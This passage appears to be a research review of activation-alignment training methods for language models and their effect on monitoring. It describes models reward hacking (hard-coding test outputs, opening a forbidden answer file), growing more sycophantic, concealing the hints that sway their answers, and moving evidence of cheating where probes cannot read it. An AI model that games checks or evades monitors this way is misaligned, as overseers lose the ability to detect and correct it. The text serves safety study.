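Preference training offers a simpler setting because the pairs already exist, so there is no need to sample attempts. An early project is *Representation Preference Optimisation* (Clark, 2024), a code repository. In its subtitle, Clark claims that aligning internal states generalises better than aligning outputs. Clark planned to compare the method with a baseline at three model sizes, averaging over five random seeds. The project is of historical interest because Clark framed the question as one of generalisation. A loss on outputs may teach the model which texts to prefer in the training data, while a loss on activations may change something that also applies elsewhere.

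*REPO*, a 2026 detoxification method, pulls the representations of toxic continuations toward those of harmless ones, treating detoxification as a preference problem at each token. It aims to fix a weakness in DPO and similar methods, which make toxic text less likely but leave toxic directions that a linear probe can still find, and whose effect adversarial prompts or a little further training can undo.

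In this setting, the training aims to make the model represent toxic and non-toxic text alike, which leaves an attacker less to recover. But by the second argument for separation, this might also make the model worse at recognising toxic text, which it needs to do when moderating a forum, for instance. Losing the distinction would do more harm for reasoning errors, because recognising a mistake is part of solving the problem.

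Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Adversarial Regularization for Offline Preference Optimization*, use activations for a different purpose. DPO keeps the trained model close to a frozen reference model by comparing token probabilities. Jiang and colleagues argue that this is a poor measure of similar behaviour, because "Hi there" is close to "Hit there" in tokens but closer to "Good morning to you" in meaning. Their method, GANPO, therefore adds a penalty on the distance between the two models' hidden states:

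$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} + \lambda\, D(p_\theta \,\Vert\, p_{\text{ref}})$$

Here $p_\theta$ and $p_{\text{ref}}$ are the distributions of last-layer states in the trained and the reference model, and $D$ measures how different they are. These distributions have no formula, so GANPO estimates the difference with discriminators, small networks that learn to tell the two models' states apart. The trained model learns to make its states harder to tell apart from the reference model's.

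GANPO uses one discriminator for preferred texts and another for rejected ones. Its loss pulls the trained model's states on each kind of text toward the reference model's states on the same kind, and never pulls states on rejected texts toward those on preferred texts. Each discriminator also learns to give a low score to the reference model's states on the other kind of text. The method therefore probably preserves whatever separation the reference model already had between the two kinds.

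According to Jiang and colleagues, adding GANPO consistently improved several models' results on AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark of open-ended instructions. It also made training more robust to noise and unfamiliar data, with similar performance on other tasks. These results suggest that hidden states are a useful place to limit how far a model drifts. They aren't evidence for either drawing failed runs toward successful ones or pushing them away, because GANPO compares the old model with the new one, not failed runs with successful ones.

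### Do the two approaches conflict?

Pulling and pushing conflict if they act on the same activation with opposite aims. When Wang and colleagues pulled successes together and pushed them away from failures at the same token, the results were worse than with pulling alone. None of the experiments above applies the two at different tokens of the same run, so any claim that each suits different tokens is an inference.

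One option is to draw the failed run toward the successful one at the state that causes the error, and push it away after the error appears. In the shopping example, the cause is the state after "4 × 3 =", which leads to 7 instead of 12. Drawing that state toward the successful run makes sense because the text so far is correct and a better continuation exists. Once the model has written 7, pushing away makes more sense, because a state like the one after a correct 12 would make the error harder to notice. The model could then learn to continue with a correction.

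Drawing runs together and pushing them apart could also be applied at different layers, because later positions can't attend to the final layer's output. Training could draw late-layer states together where the runs are about to diverge, and keep middle-layer states distinct afterwards so that the model can detect the mistake at later tokens. Both require finding the decisive step first, and a verifier that checks only the final answer can't locate it.

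The division would not suit every task. FailPatch pulls a robot's states toward successful ones *after* the first visible mistake, and this still helps, probably because a robot can often retry a failed grasp.

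## What if the successful pattern is the wrong target?

Moving activations toward a target may not help if the model behaved badly in the reference run, if the activations associated with success can also occur without success, or if the verifier accepted a run that cheated.

### Consistency training on misaligned models

ACT and BCT copy the model's behaviour on the clean prompt without grading it. Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, tested what happens when that behaviour is bad. They built 108 "model organisms", open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters that they fine-tuned to misbehave in one of four ways:

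- **Reward hacking:** the model games a test, for example by writing a function that only returns the outputs the test expects.
- **Emergent misalignment:** after training on risky financial advice, the model gives harmful answers to unrelated questions.
- **Spurious correlation:** the model rates a restaurant review as positive because it mentions the ambiance.
- **Sycophancy:** after about 20 maths examples in which the user is right and the model agrees, the model also agrees with users who are wrong.

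They then trained the organisms further with seven consistency methods. Two were ACT and BCT, and in the other five the model writes its own training answers. Self-confidence uses the most probable of three answers. Diverse decoding generates three answers in different ways, and a separate ranking model picks one. Multi-view keeps an answer only if it agrees with the model's answer in another format. In self-refinement the model revises a draft, and in self-rewarding it grades its answer and puts the grade before it. The baseline, plain self-training, uses the model's most likely answer without any selection.

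The table gives the average change in the rate of misbehaviour, in percentage points, for models with 7 to 20 billion parameters.

| | Reward hacking | Emergent misalignment | Spurious correlation | Sycophancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rate before (%) | 76.1 | 18.0 | 40.3 | 77.6 |
| ACT | −55.2 | −17.2 | +9.5 | +18.8 |
| BCT | −48.5 | −17.5 | −13.2 | +10.0 |
| Self-confidence | −2.8 | 0.0 | +2.2 | +4.2 |
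| Diverse decoding | −27.7 | +0.2 | −3.9 | −1.7 |
| Multi-view | −2.0 | −1.4 | +2.5 | +4.2 |
| Self-refinement | −11.6 | −5.3 | +0.1 | +7.8 |
| Self-rewarding | −1.5 | −1.9 | −2.7 | +6.0 |
| Plain self-training | −7.1 | −0.8 | +1.2 | −0.7 |

ACT had the largest effects, both good and bad. It reduced reward hacking in all 20 runs and emergent misalignment in 19 of 20, but it reduced sycophancy in only two of 20 and increased it more on average than any other method. BCT followed the same pattern except on spurious correlations, where it helped on average and ACT hurt, though neither result was statistically significant.

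### Why did ACT make sycophancy worse?

ACT reduced sycophancy when Irpan and colleagues used it on ordinary models. Africa and Mani attribute their different result to the starting models. An ordinary model usually answers the clean prompt honestly, but their model organisms were already sycophantic, so training often copied sycophantic behaviour.

That explanation doesn't quite fit their example of a training pair. The clean prompt is just a request for the greatest common divisor of 56 and 21, with no suggested answer for the model to agree with. The altered prompt includes a suggested answer of 14 and ends with a question about whether that is right. According to the paper's appendix, ACT compares the overlapping ends of the two prompts, but these two end in different words. Either ACT had almost nothing to compare, or it matched unrelated tokens, which made the model's behaviour diverge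 when Irpan and colleagues tried it.

There are also signs that ACT and BCT damaged the models. In one table, they average 28% and 26% on MMLU, where guessing would score 25%, while the five other methods average 52–53%. On GPQA, a set of hard science questions with four options, ACT scored 5% and BCT 1.5%, so the models often can't have given a valid answer. Such damage would cast doubt on the best results as well as the worst. A model that can no longer write a working function also can't exploit the function's tests very well. The judge for sycophancy could only choose between "agreed" and "corrected", so it may have counted some garbled replies as agreement. However, the paper's capability tables contradict each other, so it isn't clear how much damage there was.

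The clean prompts may have been better targets for emergent misalignment. The model organisms learned to give bad advice on prompts that include a sentence in which the user offers to take significant risks, and the clean prompts omit that sentence.

### When the harm disappeared

Averaged over the five methods that write training answers, sycophancy rose by 19.8 points in the base version of Llama-3.1-8B but fell by 0.2 points in the instruction-tuned version. Africa and Mani conclude that the usual post-training protects against this harm. They compared the two versions only for those five methods, so the result doesn't show that ACT is safe on an instruction-tuned model.

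The same figures suggest that the harm was less widespread than the averages imply. The five methods raised sycophancy by an average of 4.1 points across five models. If sycophancy rose by 19.8 points in one model, it rose by an average of only about 0.2 points in the other four. The paper's main statistic, that only 25% of all runs reduced sycophancy, doesn't distinguish runs that left it unchanged from runs that increased it.

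Plain self-training didn't raise sycophancy on average either, which might mean that the harm comes from how a method selects its training answers. The paper includes a simple theory of this. Let $s$ be the score a method uses to choose among $k$ answers, and let $\eta(s)$ be the probability that an answer with score $s$ is misaligned. The chosen answer is then misaligned with probability

$$P(\text{misaligned}) = \mathbb{E}\big[\eta(\max(s_1, \dots, s_k))\big]$$

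If $\eta$ rises with the score, selection makes things worse, and a larger $k$ makes them worse still. Suppose a model agrees with a wrong claim in 60% of its answers, and those answers always score highest. The best of three answers then agrees with the claim unless all three disagree with it, so the probability that it agrees is $1 - 0.4^3$, or about 94%.

In practice $\eta$ varied little, usually by less than 10 points. For reward hacking, using a single answer worked about as well as choosing the best of up to 16. Africa and Mani therefore think most of the effect comes from the change in the kind of text the model trains on. They also suggest that training suppresses brittle behaviour and strengthens coherent behaviour. Sycophantic answers follow a fixed template of validation and praise, while reward hacks take many forms. When an 8-billion-parameter model and a 70-billion-parameter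 model answered the same prompts, their answers differed about ten times as much for reward hacking as for sycophancy.

If so, training that reduces a behaviour in a weaker model could increase it in a stronger one. In 70-billion-parameter models, the five answer-writing methods did not reduce reward hacking in any of ten runs and raised it by 23.0 points on average, although emergent misalignment fell in all ten. These results are preliminary, with one random seed per configuration and no ACT runs, but a consistency method that looks safe on a small model may need testing again on a large one.

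Anyone aligning successful and failed runs should check the reference behaviour before copying it. The jailbreak version of ACT did this by using only pairs in which the model refused the plain request. A verifier does something similar for maths, but it checks only the answer, so it wouldn't detect a bad habit that all the model's successful runs share, such as flattering the user.

### Rewarding the internal sign of success

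Even if the successful runs are good, their activations may be easy to imitate without succeeding. Hajrullahu (2025), in *Learning from Within*, a master's thesis, tested this with a reward computed from hidden states. Let $\bar h^{(l)}$ be the average hidden state over all tokens of an answer at layer $l$, from 0 to $L$. The reward measures how far this average moves from layer to layer and how sharply it changes course:

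$$E = \frac{1}{Z}\Big(\operatorname*{mean}_l \big\lVert \bar h^{(l+1)} - \bar h^{(l)} \big\rVert + \operatorname*{mean}_l \big\lVert \bar h^{(l+1)} - 2\bar h^{(l)} + \bar h^{(l-1)} \big\rVert\Big)$$

where $Z$ is the straight-line distance from $\bar h^{(0)}$ to $\bar h^{(L)}$. If the states at three successive layers are (0, 0), (1, 0) and (2, 0), the path is straight and $E$ is 0.5. With a detour through (1, 1), $E$ rises to about 1.71, although the path ends at the same point. Nothing in the formula refers to whether the answer is right.

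Hajrullahu first recorded $E$ during ordinary GRPO training of three Qwen2.5 models, with eight attempts at each of 512 maths problems. Correct attempts tended to have higher $E$, with an AUC of 72% for the 1.5B model, 62% for the 3B model and 78% for the 7B model.

He then used $E$ as the only reward. It rose as intended, but accuracy on the main maths test collapsed:

| Model | Test | Untrained (%) | Trained on correctness and format (%) | Trained on $E$ only (%) |
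|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | Math12k | 50 | 60 | 0 |
| 1.5B | GSM8K, lenient scoring | 58 | 60 | 53 |
| 3B | Math12k | 64 | 70 | 0 |
| 3B | GSM8K, lenient scoring | 61 | 59 | 13 |
| 7B | Math12k | 73 | 80 | 4 |
| 7B | GSM8K, lenient scoring | 77 | 82 | 76 |

Hajrullahu stopped the 1.5B run after 55 of 345 steps and the 3B run after 115, because accuracy showed no sign of recovering. In the completed 7B run, accuracy during training briefly exceeded 50% and then fell toward zero while $E$ kept rising.

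Part of the collapse is a formatting problem. The Math12k grader rejects any answer outside the `\boxed{}` command, and $E$ did not reward using it, whereas 10% of the ordinary reward was for format. With lenient scoring on GSM8K, the 1.5B and 7B models lost only 5 points and 1 point respectively, so they could apparently still do most of the maths. Under a stricter form of GSM8K scoring, both improved on their untrained versions. The 3B model's fall from 61% to 13% under lenient scoring is harder to explain by format alone. A run that rewarded both $E$ and correct formatting would have separated the two effects.

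The AUC may also have made $E$ look more useful than it was. It compares attempts at different problems, so a signal that is higher on easy problems would do well, whereas GRPO compares attempts at the *same* problem. Hajrullahu rescaled $E$ so that the best-scoring of five attempts received 1 and the worst-scoring 0, even if all five were right or all five were wrong. In those cases a verifier's reward would give no learning signal, but the rescaled $E$ still gives one, and it can only teach the model something other than correctness.

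After an epoch of training on $E$, the AUC dropped to about chance for the two smaller models. For the 7B model, the thesis gives an AUC of 59% in a table but 81% in the text. A signal that predicts success in one model's runs can therefore stop predicting it once training selects for that signal. GRPO only favours answers whose hidden states score well, whereas an alignment loss would act on the hidden states directly, so it may even more easily produce the pattern without the success.

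### A reward trained on correct and incorrect steps

*PAIR* (Kim, In and colleagues, 2026), a later attempt at internal rewards, worked better. It trained probes on steps from agents' runs that were labelled correct or incorrect, and used the probes' output as a reward for each step in GRPO.

Kim and colleagues found that an ordinary hidden-state probe tends to measure whether a step fits what came before, a bias that matters for any success target. In a run without mistakes, a step that fits is usually also correct, but after a mistake, a step that fits may be wrong. Suppose a run in the shopping example has written "4 × 3 = 7". Continuing with "30 + 7 = 37" fits the text, while going back to correct the 7 doesn't. When they built test cases of this kind for agents, all their hidden-state probes scored at or below chance, so using them as a reward would discourage the model from correcting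 itself. A centroid of clean successful runs might have the same bias.

Probes that read attention patterns did much better on these cases but worse on runs without mistakes. PAIR therefore combines the two. With $h$ the hidden state at the last token of the step, $a$ a list of attention statistics from all layers and $\sigma$ a function that turns any number into one between 0 and 1, it computes

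$$s_1 = \sigma(w_1 \cdot h + b_1), \qquad s_2 = \sigma(w_2 \cdot [a;\, s_1] + b_2)$$

The researchers train $s_1$ on clean runs and freeze it. They then train $s_2$ on runs with and without earlier mistakes, so it learns when to correct $s_1$. This correction also worked on kinds of mistakes missing from its training data. Leaving out one of the four kinds lowered the AUC by at most 2.5 points.

The table shows how often Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct completed tasks on two tool-use benchmarks after GRPO with different rewards.

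| Reward | GTA (%) | ToolBench (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Final outcome only | 18.5 | 38.8 |
| Last-token hidden-state probe | 13.7 | 38.4 |
| CoE-C (change between layers) | 17.2 | 40.3 |
| GPT-4o-mini grading each step | 23.9 | 42.0 |
| PAIR score | 23.0 | 41.5 |
| PAIR score relative to the run's average so far | 24.9 | 45.0 |

These are averages over three training runs. The full method's lead over outcome-only training is about 2.5 standard errors on ToolBench and about 1.6 on GTA, so the evidence is moderate. The plain hidden-state probe did no better than the outcome reward on either benchmark, even though its AUC on individual GTA steps was 90%.

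PAIR differs from Hajrullahu's design mainly because it learned its score from external correctness labels before GRPO began. His reward never used correctness, either to define the signal or during training. PAIR's score needs no known answer while GRPO is running, but the main description of the method doesn't specify whether the final outcome is also rewarded. PAIR's success is therefore not clear evidence that internal signals can replace an external check during training.

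This uncertainty matters because CoE-C didn't cause a collapse when used as a reward, even though it belongs to the same family of signals as $E$ and Kim and colleagues didn't train it on labels. If all the step-level rewards were added to the outcome reward, that alone could explain why. Other possible reasons are that PAIR's experiments used different tasks and rewarded each step instead of the whole answer. The most direct test would be to combine $E$ with a correctness reward, as Hajrullahu suggests.

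### Accepted runs that cheated or guessed

A run can pass an external check for the wrong reason. Suppose a model attempts a programming task 16 times and ten runs pass the unit tests. Seven solve the task, and the other three just hard-code the expected outputs.

Let the first coordinate of a hidden state represent working on the actual task, and the second represent exploiting the tests. If the honest runs are at (1, 0) and the exploits at (0.2, 1), the centroid of the ten accepted runs is

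$$0.7 \times (1, 0) + 0.3 \times (0.2, 1) = (0.76, 0.30)$$

Suppose a failed run at (0.4, 0) is an honest attempt with a bug. Moving it halfway to the centroid puts it at (0.58, 0.15). It has moved toward the honest solutions, but it has also picked up some of the exploit.

Ordinary GRPO has a related problem. It rewards the three exploits as much as the seven solutions, which makes the exploits more likely. A contaminated centroid also pushes the failed runs toward the exploits, including runs in which the model never tried to cheat.

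Removing all three exploits would restore the target to (1, 0). A realistic filter might catch two and discard one honest run, leaving six honest runs and one exploit. The centroid would then be about (0.89, 0.14), with less than half the original contamination. The filter should also apply to the reward, because otherwise GRPO would keep reinforcing the runs that the centroid leaves out.

How much contamination matters depends on how a method builds its target:

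- A coordinate-wise median, which FailPatch uses, would be (1, 0) here even without a filter, because most of the runs are honest. With real, noisy activations it would shift somewhat.
- Choosing the nearest successful runs, as FailPatch also does, could make matters worse. A failed run at (0.2, 0.9) that tried to exploit the tests and missed one has the three exploits as its nearest neighbours. With a target built from those three, training would teach it to finish the cheat.
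- Hidden-Align compares every pair of successful runs. Ten runs form 45 pairs, and 21 of them match an honest run with an exploit, so nearly half of the loss would pull the two kinds together.

Guessing contaminates the target in a similar way. Suppose a model solves 40% of the questions on a four-option test and guesses at random on the rest. It gets another 15% right by luck, so lucky guesses make up 15 of every 55 accepted runs, or 27%. They may do little harm at the answer itself if late-layer states mostly encode the answer, as in Rana's experiments. They matter more at the reasoning steps, where a lucky run contains a mistake that the target should leave out.

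A filter also has to detect the particular fault. Africa and Mani selected training answers with an independent reward model, a network trained to score answer quality. Sycophancy still fell in only two of 20 runs, though the average rise was small, at 1.5 points. FailPatch's filter checks for visible mistakes, which a program that exploits its tests might not have.

The case against contaminated targets rests on simple arithmetic rather than experimental evidence. Real exploits may not lie along one separate direction, and the task loss could counteract the pull toward them. An experiment could measure the effect by planting a known exploit in 0%, 10% and 30% of the accepted runs, keeping the rewards the same, and counting how often the exploit appears on new tasks after training.

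## Does training on activations make models harder to monitor?

Developers read activations partly to catch what a model leaves out of its text. The Decoder's *AI safety tests have a new problem* gives an example from Anthropic's audit of Claude Opus 4.6. In 10 of 16 evaluations, a tool that translates activations into English found signs more than 5% of the time that the model recognised it was being tested. In most of them, the model's own text hardly ever mentioned this.

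A loss that reshapes activations might remove the signal that a monitoring tool detects without changing the behaviour it indicates. In experiments at Goodfire, a company that develops tools for reading neural networks, one kind of training disabled the original detector, but the model also stopped cheating and a newly fitted detector worked. Apparently nobody has run this test on a model trained to match its activations across successful and failed runs.

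### How the sign could disappear

Suppose a probe reports cheating when the first coordinate of a hidden state is above 0.5. Honest runs have hidden state (0, 0) and cheating runs have (1, 0). If training penalises the first coordinate, the model can avoid the penalty by no longer cheating, or by cheating with hidden state (0, 1) instead. In the second case, later layers can still use the information, but the probe doesn't detect it, and the model keeps any reward it gets from cheating.

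Matching activations between runs puts no detector in the loss, so there is no particular probe to fool. However, the loss acts on every linear probe at once. If a probe reads the direction $v$, of length 1, then

$$\big(v \cdot h - v \cdot t\big)^2 \le \lVert h - t \rVert^2$$

where $h$ is the failed run's state and $t$ its target. As the distance shrinks to zero, every such probe gives the same reading on both. Moving the evidence to another direction doesn't help the model here, because (0, 1) is as far from (0, 0) as (1, 0) is.

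A matching loss makes evidence harder to hide at the layers and tokens it covers, but also leaves less evidence there for a monitor to read. The behaviour could survive through layers or tokens that the loss doesn't cover. After ACT, for instance, the state that a probe reads at the end of the prompt might be much like the clean one, while the reply still draws on the user's remark.

Whether the behaviour survives probably depends on the rest of the training. Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, analysed a simple linear network after blocking the direction that encodes an unwanted concept. The concept reappears along another direction, and it reappears faster when the task loss still strongly favours using it. ACT alone has no task loss, so by this argument nothing pushes the model to keep using the cue. Adding an alignment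 loss to RLVR looks riskier, because a verifier that accepts cheating keeps rewarding it. This argument extrapolates from a toy model, but earlier studies of real models have also found that training against a monitor can change the monitor's inputs without stopping the misbehaviour.

### Obfuscation and rate matching

The same problem can arise in a model's written reasoning. *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching* (Imran, Gupta et al., 2026) defines obfuscation as suppressing any mention of a cue that still influences the model. BCT could plausibly cause this because the clean-prompt answers it trains on never mention the cue, so training penalises any reply that does.

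Their alternative, rate matching, looks only at a chosen property of each reply, such as whether the final answer is the one the cue suggests. The model writes 128 replies to the clean prompt and 128 to the altered one. Let $T_i$ be 1 if reply $i$ to the altered prompt follows the cue and 0 if not, and let $p_{\text{altered}}$ and $p_{\text{clean}}$ be the shares of replies that give the suggested answer. The reward is

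$$r_i = -\big(p_{\text{altered}} - p_{\text{clean}}\big)\big(T_i - p_{\text{altered}}\big)$$

If the shares are 40% and 5%, a reply that follows the cue gets −0.35 × 0.6 = −0.21, and one that doesn't gets +0.14. Once the shares are equal, every reward is zero. The reward doesn't depend on the reasoning, so the model can mention the cue without directly lowering its reward.

Imran and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and GPT OSS 20B on one kind of cue, someone else's argument for a wrong answer. They then tested the models with that cue and five others on Humanity's Last Exam, a very difficult set of questions. They counted how often adding a cue made a model switch to the answer the cue suggested, and how often the replies that switched mentioned the cue.

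| Compared with the untrained model | BCT | Rate matching |
|---|---|---|
| Following the trained cue | Fell in both models | Fell in both, but by less |
| Following the five new cues (average) | Fell in Llama, no clear change in GPT OSS | Fell in both |
| Mentioning the trained cue | Fell in both | Fell in GPT OSS only |
| Mentioning the new cues (average) | Fell in both | Rose in GPT OSS, no clear change in Llama |

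A control that applied BCT to two copies of the clean prompt left the rate of mentions about the same, so the drop comes from the consistency objective. When training included a second kind of cue, rate matching also reduced mentions, though much less than BCT.

The measure of obfuscation is imperfect because the rate at which replies mention the cue can fall even when the model conceals nothing new. The models answer only about 10–18% of these questions correctly, so many answers are close to guesses and can switch by chance. Suppose 30 answers switch because of the cue and 10 by chance, and replies mention the cue in 80% of the first group and 20% of the second, for an overall rate of 65%. If training cuts the first group to 5 and changes nothing else, the rate drops to 40%. This effect is unlikely to explain the whole result, because in Llama, rate matching reduced the influence of the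 new cues as much as BCT did, without the drop in mentions.

There are no such results for ACT. Imran and colleagues argue that it could also cause obfuscation, but they measured only BCT. The argument is weaker for ACT, which doesn't train on replies and so never directly penalises the model for mentioning the cue. ACT might make the model mention the cue less often by weakening its trace in the activations, but that should also weaken the cue's influence.

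Other evidence suggests that BCT doesn't prevent concealment when the reward favours it. In *Verbalize Chain of Thought Reasoning*, Turpin, Arditi and colleagues used reinforcement learning that rewarded wrong answers hinted at in the prompt. Afterwards, a model without preparatory training exploited a hint without admitting it in 88% of responses. The figure was 99% for a model first given debiasing training, which was BCT according to Siegel and Turpin's *Beyond the Black Box*, and 6% for a model first trained to admit when a hint influenced it.

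### Goodfire's answer-file experiment

Fel and colleagues at Goodfire use probes to reward a model for how it reaches an answer. In their main experiment on cheating, from November 2026, Qwen3.5-9B combines given numbers to reach a target. The prompt gives only a range that contains the target and forbids opening a file that contains the exact target. A correct solution after $n$ attempts earns $0.8 + 0.2/n$, so opening the file is an easy way to get the full reward on the first attempt.

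The researchers built two detectors of cheating from the activations at layer 19. One is a linear probe trained on forbidden and permitted actions in the model's own runs, and the other is the difference between average activations on cheating and correct solutions to unrelated programming tasks. A detector scores every token, and the run's score is the highest of these. Training standardises the run's score within a group of 32 runs, multiplies it by up to 0.4 and subtracts the result from the reward. With the full multiplier of 0.4, a run that peeks and succeeds on its first attempt, with a score 1.5 standard deviations above the group average, would get 1 − 0.6 = 0.4. An honest run that succeeds on its second attempt, with a score 0.5 standard deviations below average, would get 0.9 + 0.2 = 1.1.

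The trained models then attempted chess puzzles, which also came with a forbidden answer file. They had no training on chess.

| Training | Number puzzles: opened the file (%) | Solved without it (%) | Chess: opened the file (%) | Solved without it (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 100 | 0 | 99 | 1 |
| GRPO with detector penalty | Near 0 | 96–98 | At most 0.4 | 48–71 |

Before training, the model opened the file in about 15% of the number puzzles and 30% of the chess puzzles, and solved 26% of the chess puzzles without it. A penalty based on a random direction didn't stop the cheating. Computing advantages only from attempts that hadn't opened the file stopped it in just one of three training runs.

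The count of opened files doesn't depend on the detector, so the cheating did stop. But the experiment doesn't show that a detector was needed, because the comparisons don't include a plain penalty for opening the file. *linear probes add little for verifiable reward hacking* makes the related point that probes contribute little when the cheating is already visible in the output. The number puzzles also have a second shortcut, since the target is always the lowest number in the range. The model could use that pattern to solve them without opening the file, so 96–98% may overstate how often it solved the task as intended.

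Goodfire's experiments used small models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters for harmful answers and up to 32 billion for sycophancy. Booth reported in TIME that the models were about 1/300th the size of frontier systems (*Scientists Have Found a New Way to Control AI's Behavior*). Fel told Booth that he expects larger models to represent concepts more cleanly, which would make them easier to read, but it is an open question whether the method works in frontier training.

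### What the detectors could still read

Fel and colleagues also tested whether the original probe still worked after training, and found that this depended on how training used the probe's score. In one version, the score only changes the reward, and therefore which runs become more likely. In another, gradients also flow through the score into the activations it measures, so training can lower the score without changing the model's text.

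| Experiment | Use of the detector in training | Original probe, before → after (%) | New linear probe (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer file | Reward only | 98 → 87–90 | 97–98 |
| Answer file | Gradients through the score | 98 → 57 | 97–98 |
| Harmful answers | Reward only | 87 → 84–86 | – |
| Harmful answers | Gradients through the score | 87 → 58–64 | 84–86 |

(The answer-file rows give accuracy averaged over forbidden and permitted actions, and the other rows give the AUC. Chance is 50% for both.)

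An alignment loss also sends gradients into the activations, so the rows where the original probe failed are more relevant. If a developer matched failed runs to successful ones and kept using an old probe, the probe could miss a real problem. In a longer run on harmful answers, the original probe's AUC fell to 30%, meaning it usually rated harmful answers as less harmful than safe ones. A new linear probe still reached 83–87%.

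The new probes' scores are less reassuring than they look. The trained models hardly ever cheated, so for the answer-file test they read old runs from the untrained model. The test shows that they still represent cheating when they read about it, but not that a probe would catch a new kind of cheating in their own runs. Fitting a new probe also requires labelled examples, which are easy to get when cheating means opening a particular file but much harder to get if the model cheats in a way nobody has noticed.

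Goodfire sometimes computes the reward on a frozen model that reads the policy's text. Training can't change the frozen model, so the policy can raise its reward only by writing something different. On the harmful-answer tests, this lowered the average harmfulness score on one benchmark from about 0.70 to 0.01, compared with 0.16–0.19 for training through the probe. It also led to more refusals of safe requests, at 14–20% compared with 2–10%. With much longer training, the activations stayed largely readable, but the answers turned into useless moralising passages or repeated refusals, which the frozen model scored as harmless.

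### Penalising the use of a concept

A model may need to represent something that it shouldn't act on. To refuse a harmful request, for example, it has to recognise the harm. Fel and colleagues therefore distinguish expressing a concept from relying on it. For sycophancy, they penalise the square of

$$\nu = \big(\nabla s(z) \cdot v\big)\,\big(z \cdot v\big)$$

where $z$ is a hidden state, $v$ is the direction that encodes sycophancy and $s$ is the model's preference for one answer over another. The first factor is how much the preference changes along that direction, and the second is how strongly the state points along it. If they are 0.5 and 2, $\nu$ is 1. Training can bring it to zero by making the preference ignore sycophancy, which leaves the concept readable, or by removing the concept from the state. In an image classifier, a penalty of this form led to the second outcome.

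In the language model OLMo 3 7B, the penalty kept sycophancy from rising during DPO with little loss of general ability, and similar training worked on models with 13 and 32 billion parameters. Sycophancy could still be read from the 7B model's activations. The original direction's AUC fell only from 98.1% to 93.1%, and a new linear probe classified sycophancy perfectly. Unlike the penalty, matching a failed run's activations to those of a successful one does not distinguish between whether a concept is used and whether it is present.

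### The dispute over training on interpretability signals

Goodfire's *Intentionally designing the future of AI* (February 2026) argues for using interpretability tools during training. Training data usually teaches more than developers intend. For example, maths solutions written in pirate slang teach the slang as well as the maths. Goodfire wants to split each update into parts with recognisable meanings and keep only the useful ones. The sycophancy result supports this, because a language model judged fewer than 1% of the DPO examples to be sycophantic, and filtering the data barely helped.

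Goodfire accepts that simple versions of training on activations fail. If the data rewards a concept, deleting one direction from the update only leads the model to express the concept another way. Goodfire tries to avoid working against gradient descent, for example by running a probe on a frozen copy of the model and using the probe's score as a reward. *Features as Rewards* applied this method to hallucinations and reported that the probe still worked as a monitor after training.

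Benson (2026), in *Goodfire and Training on Interpretability*, questioned whether any current method of choosing among the parts of an update adequately prevents harmful behaviour that interpretability tools can't detect. The objection is that such a choice is safe only if developers can see and correctly interpret all the parts. Otherwise, selection pressure shifts to whatever the tools can't detect, and the tools become less informative just as developers come to rely on them.

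People disagree about how much the tools miss. In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of Goodfire estimated from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B that about 90% of "neuron poles" (a neuron's positive or negative activity) have one main function. The blogger thezvi, in *I Can See Everything*, considers this important work but doesn't think it means interpretability is nearly solved. Even if the estimate is right, the objection still applies to the remaining 10%, and to behaviour that depends on combinations of neurons.

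The experiments give some support to both sides. The drop in cheating supports Goodfire, since the researchers could verify it without a probe. The failure of the original probe and the long run in which the text became useless support the critics. The new probes support Goodfire's claim that a representation can change without being lost, but only for behaviour that someone can still label. In the image classifier, a nonlinear probe could still read the concept with an AUC above 98% after the erasure of what linear probes could read. This supports the critics if developers use only linear probes, and Goodfire if they also use more flexible ones. Fel and colleagues acknowledge that models may escape monitors in other ways and that their results may not hold at frontier scale.

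As a safeguard, Goodfire proposes training with one set of tools and testing with another. Tools that take little compute would guide the training, and slower, more thorough ones would inspect the finished model. Goodfire concedes that this is hypothetical, and that tools built on the same assumptions may miss the same problems.

The safeguard of keeping some probes out of training would be harder to apply to activation alignment. A probe-based penalty targets particular directions, so developers can hold back probes for other directions. A matching loss affects every direction at the layers and tokens it covers, so no probe there is independent of training. An independent check would have to use other layers or tokens, or a separate model that reads the text.
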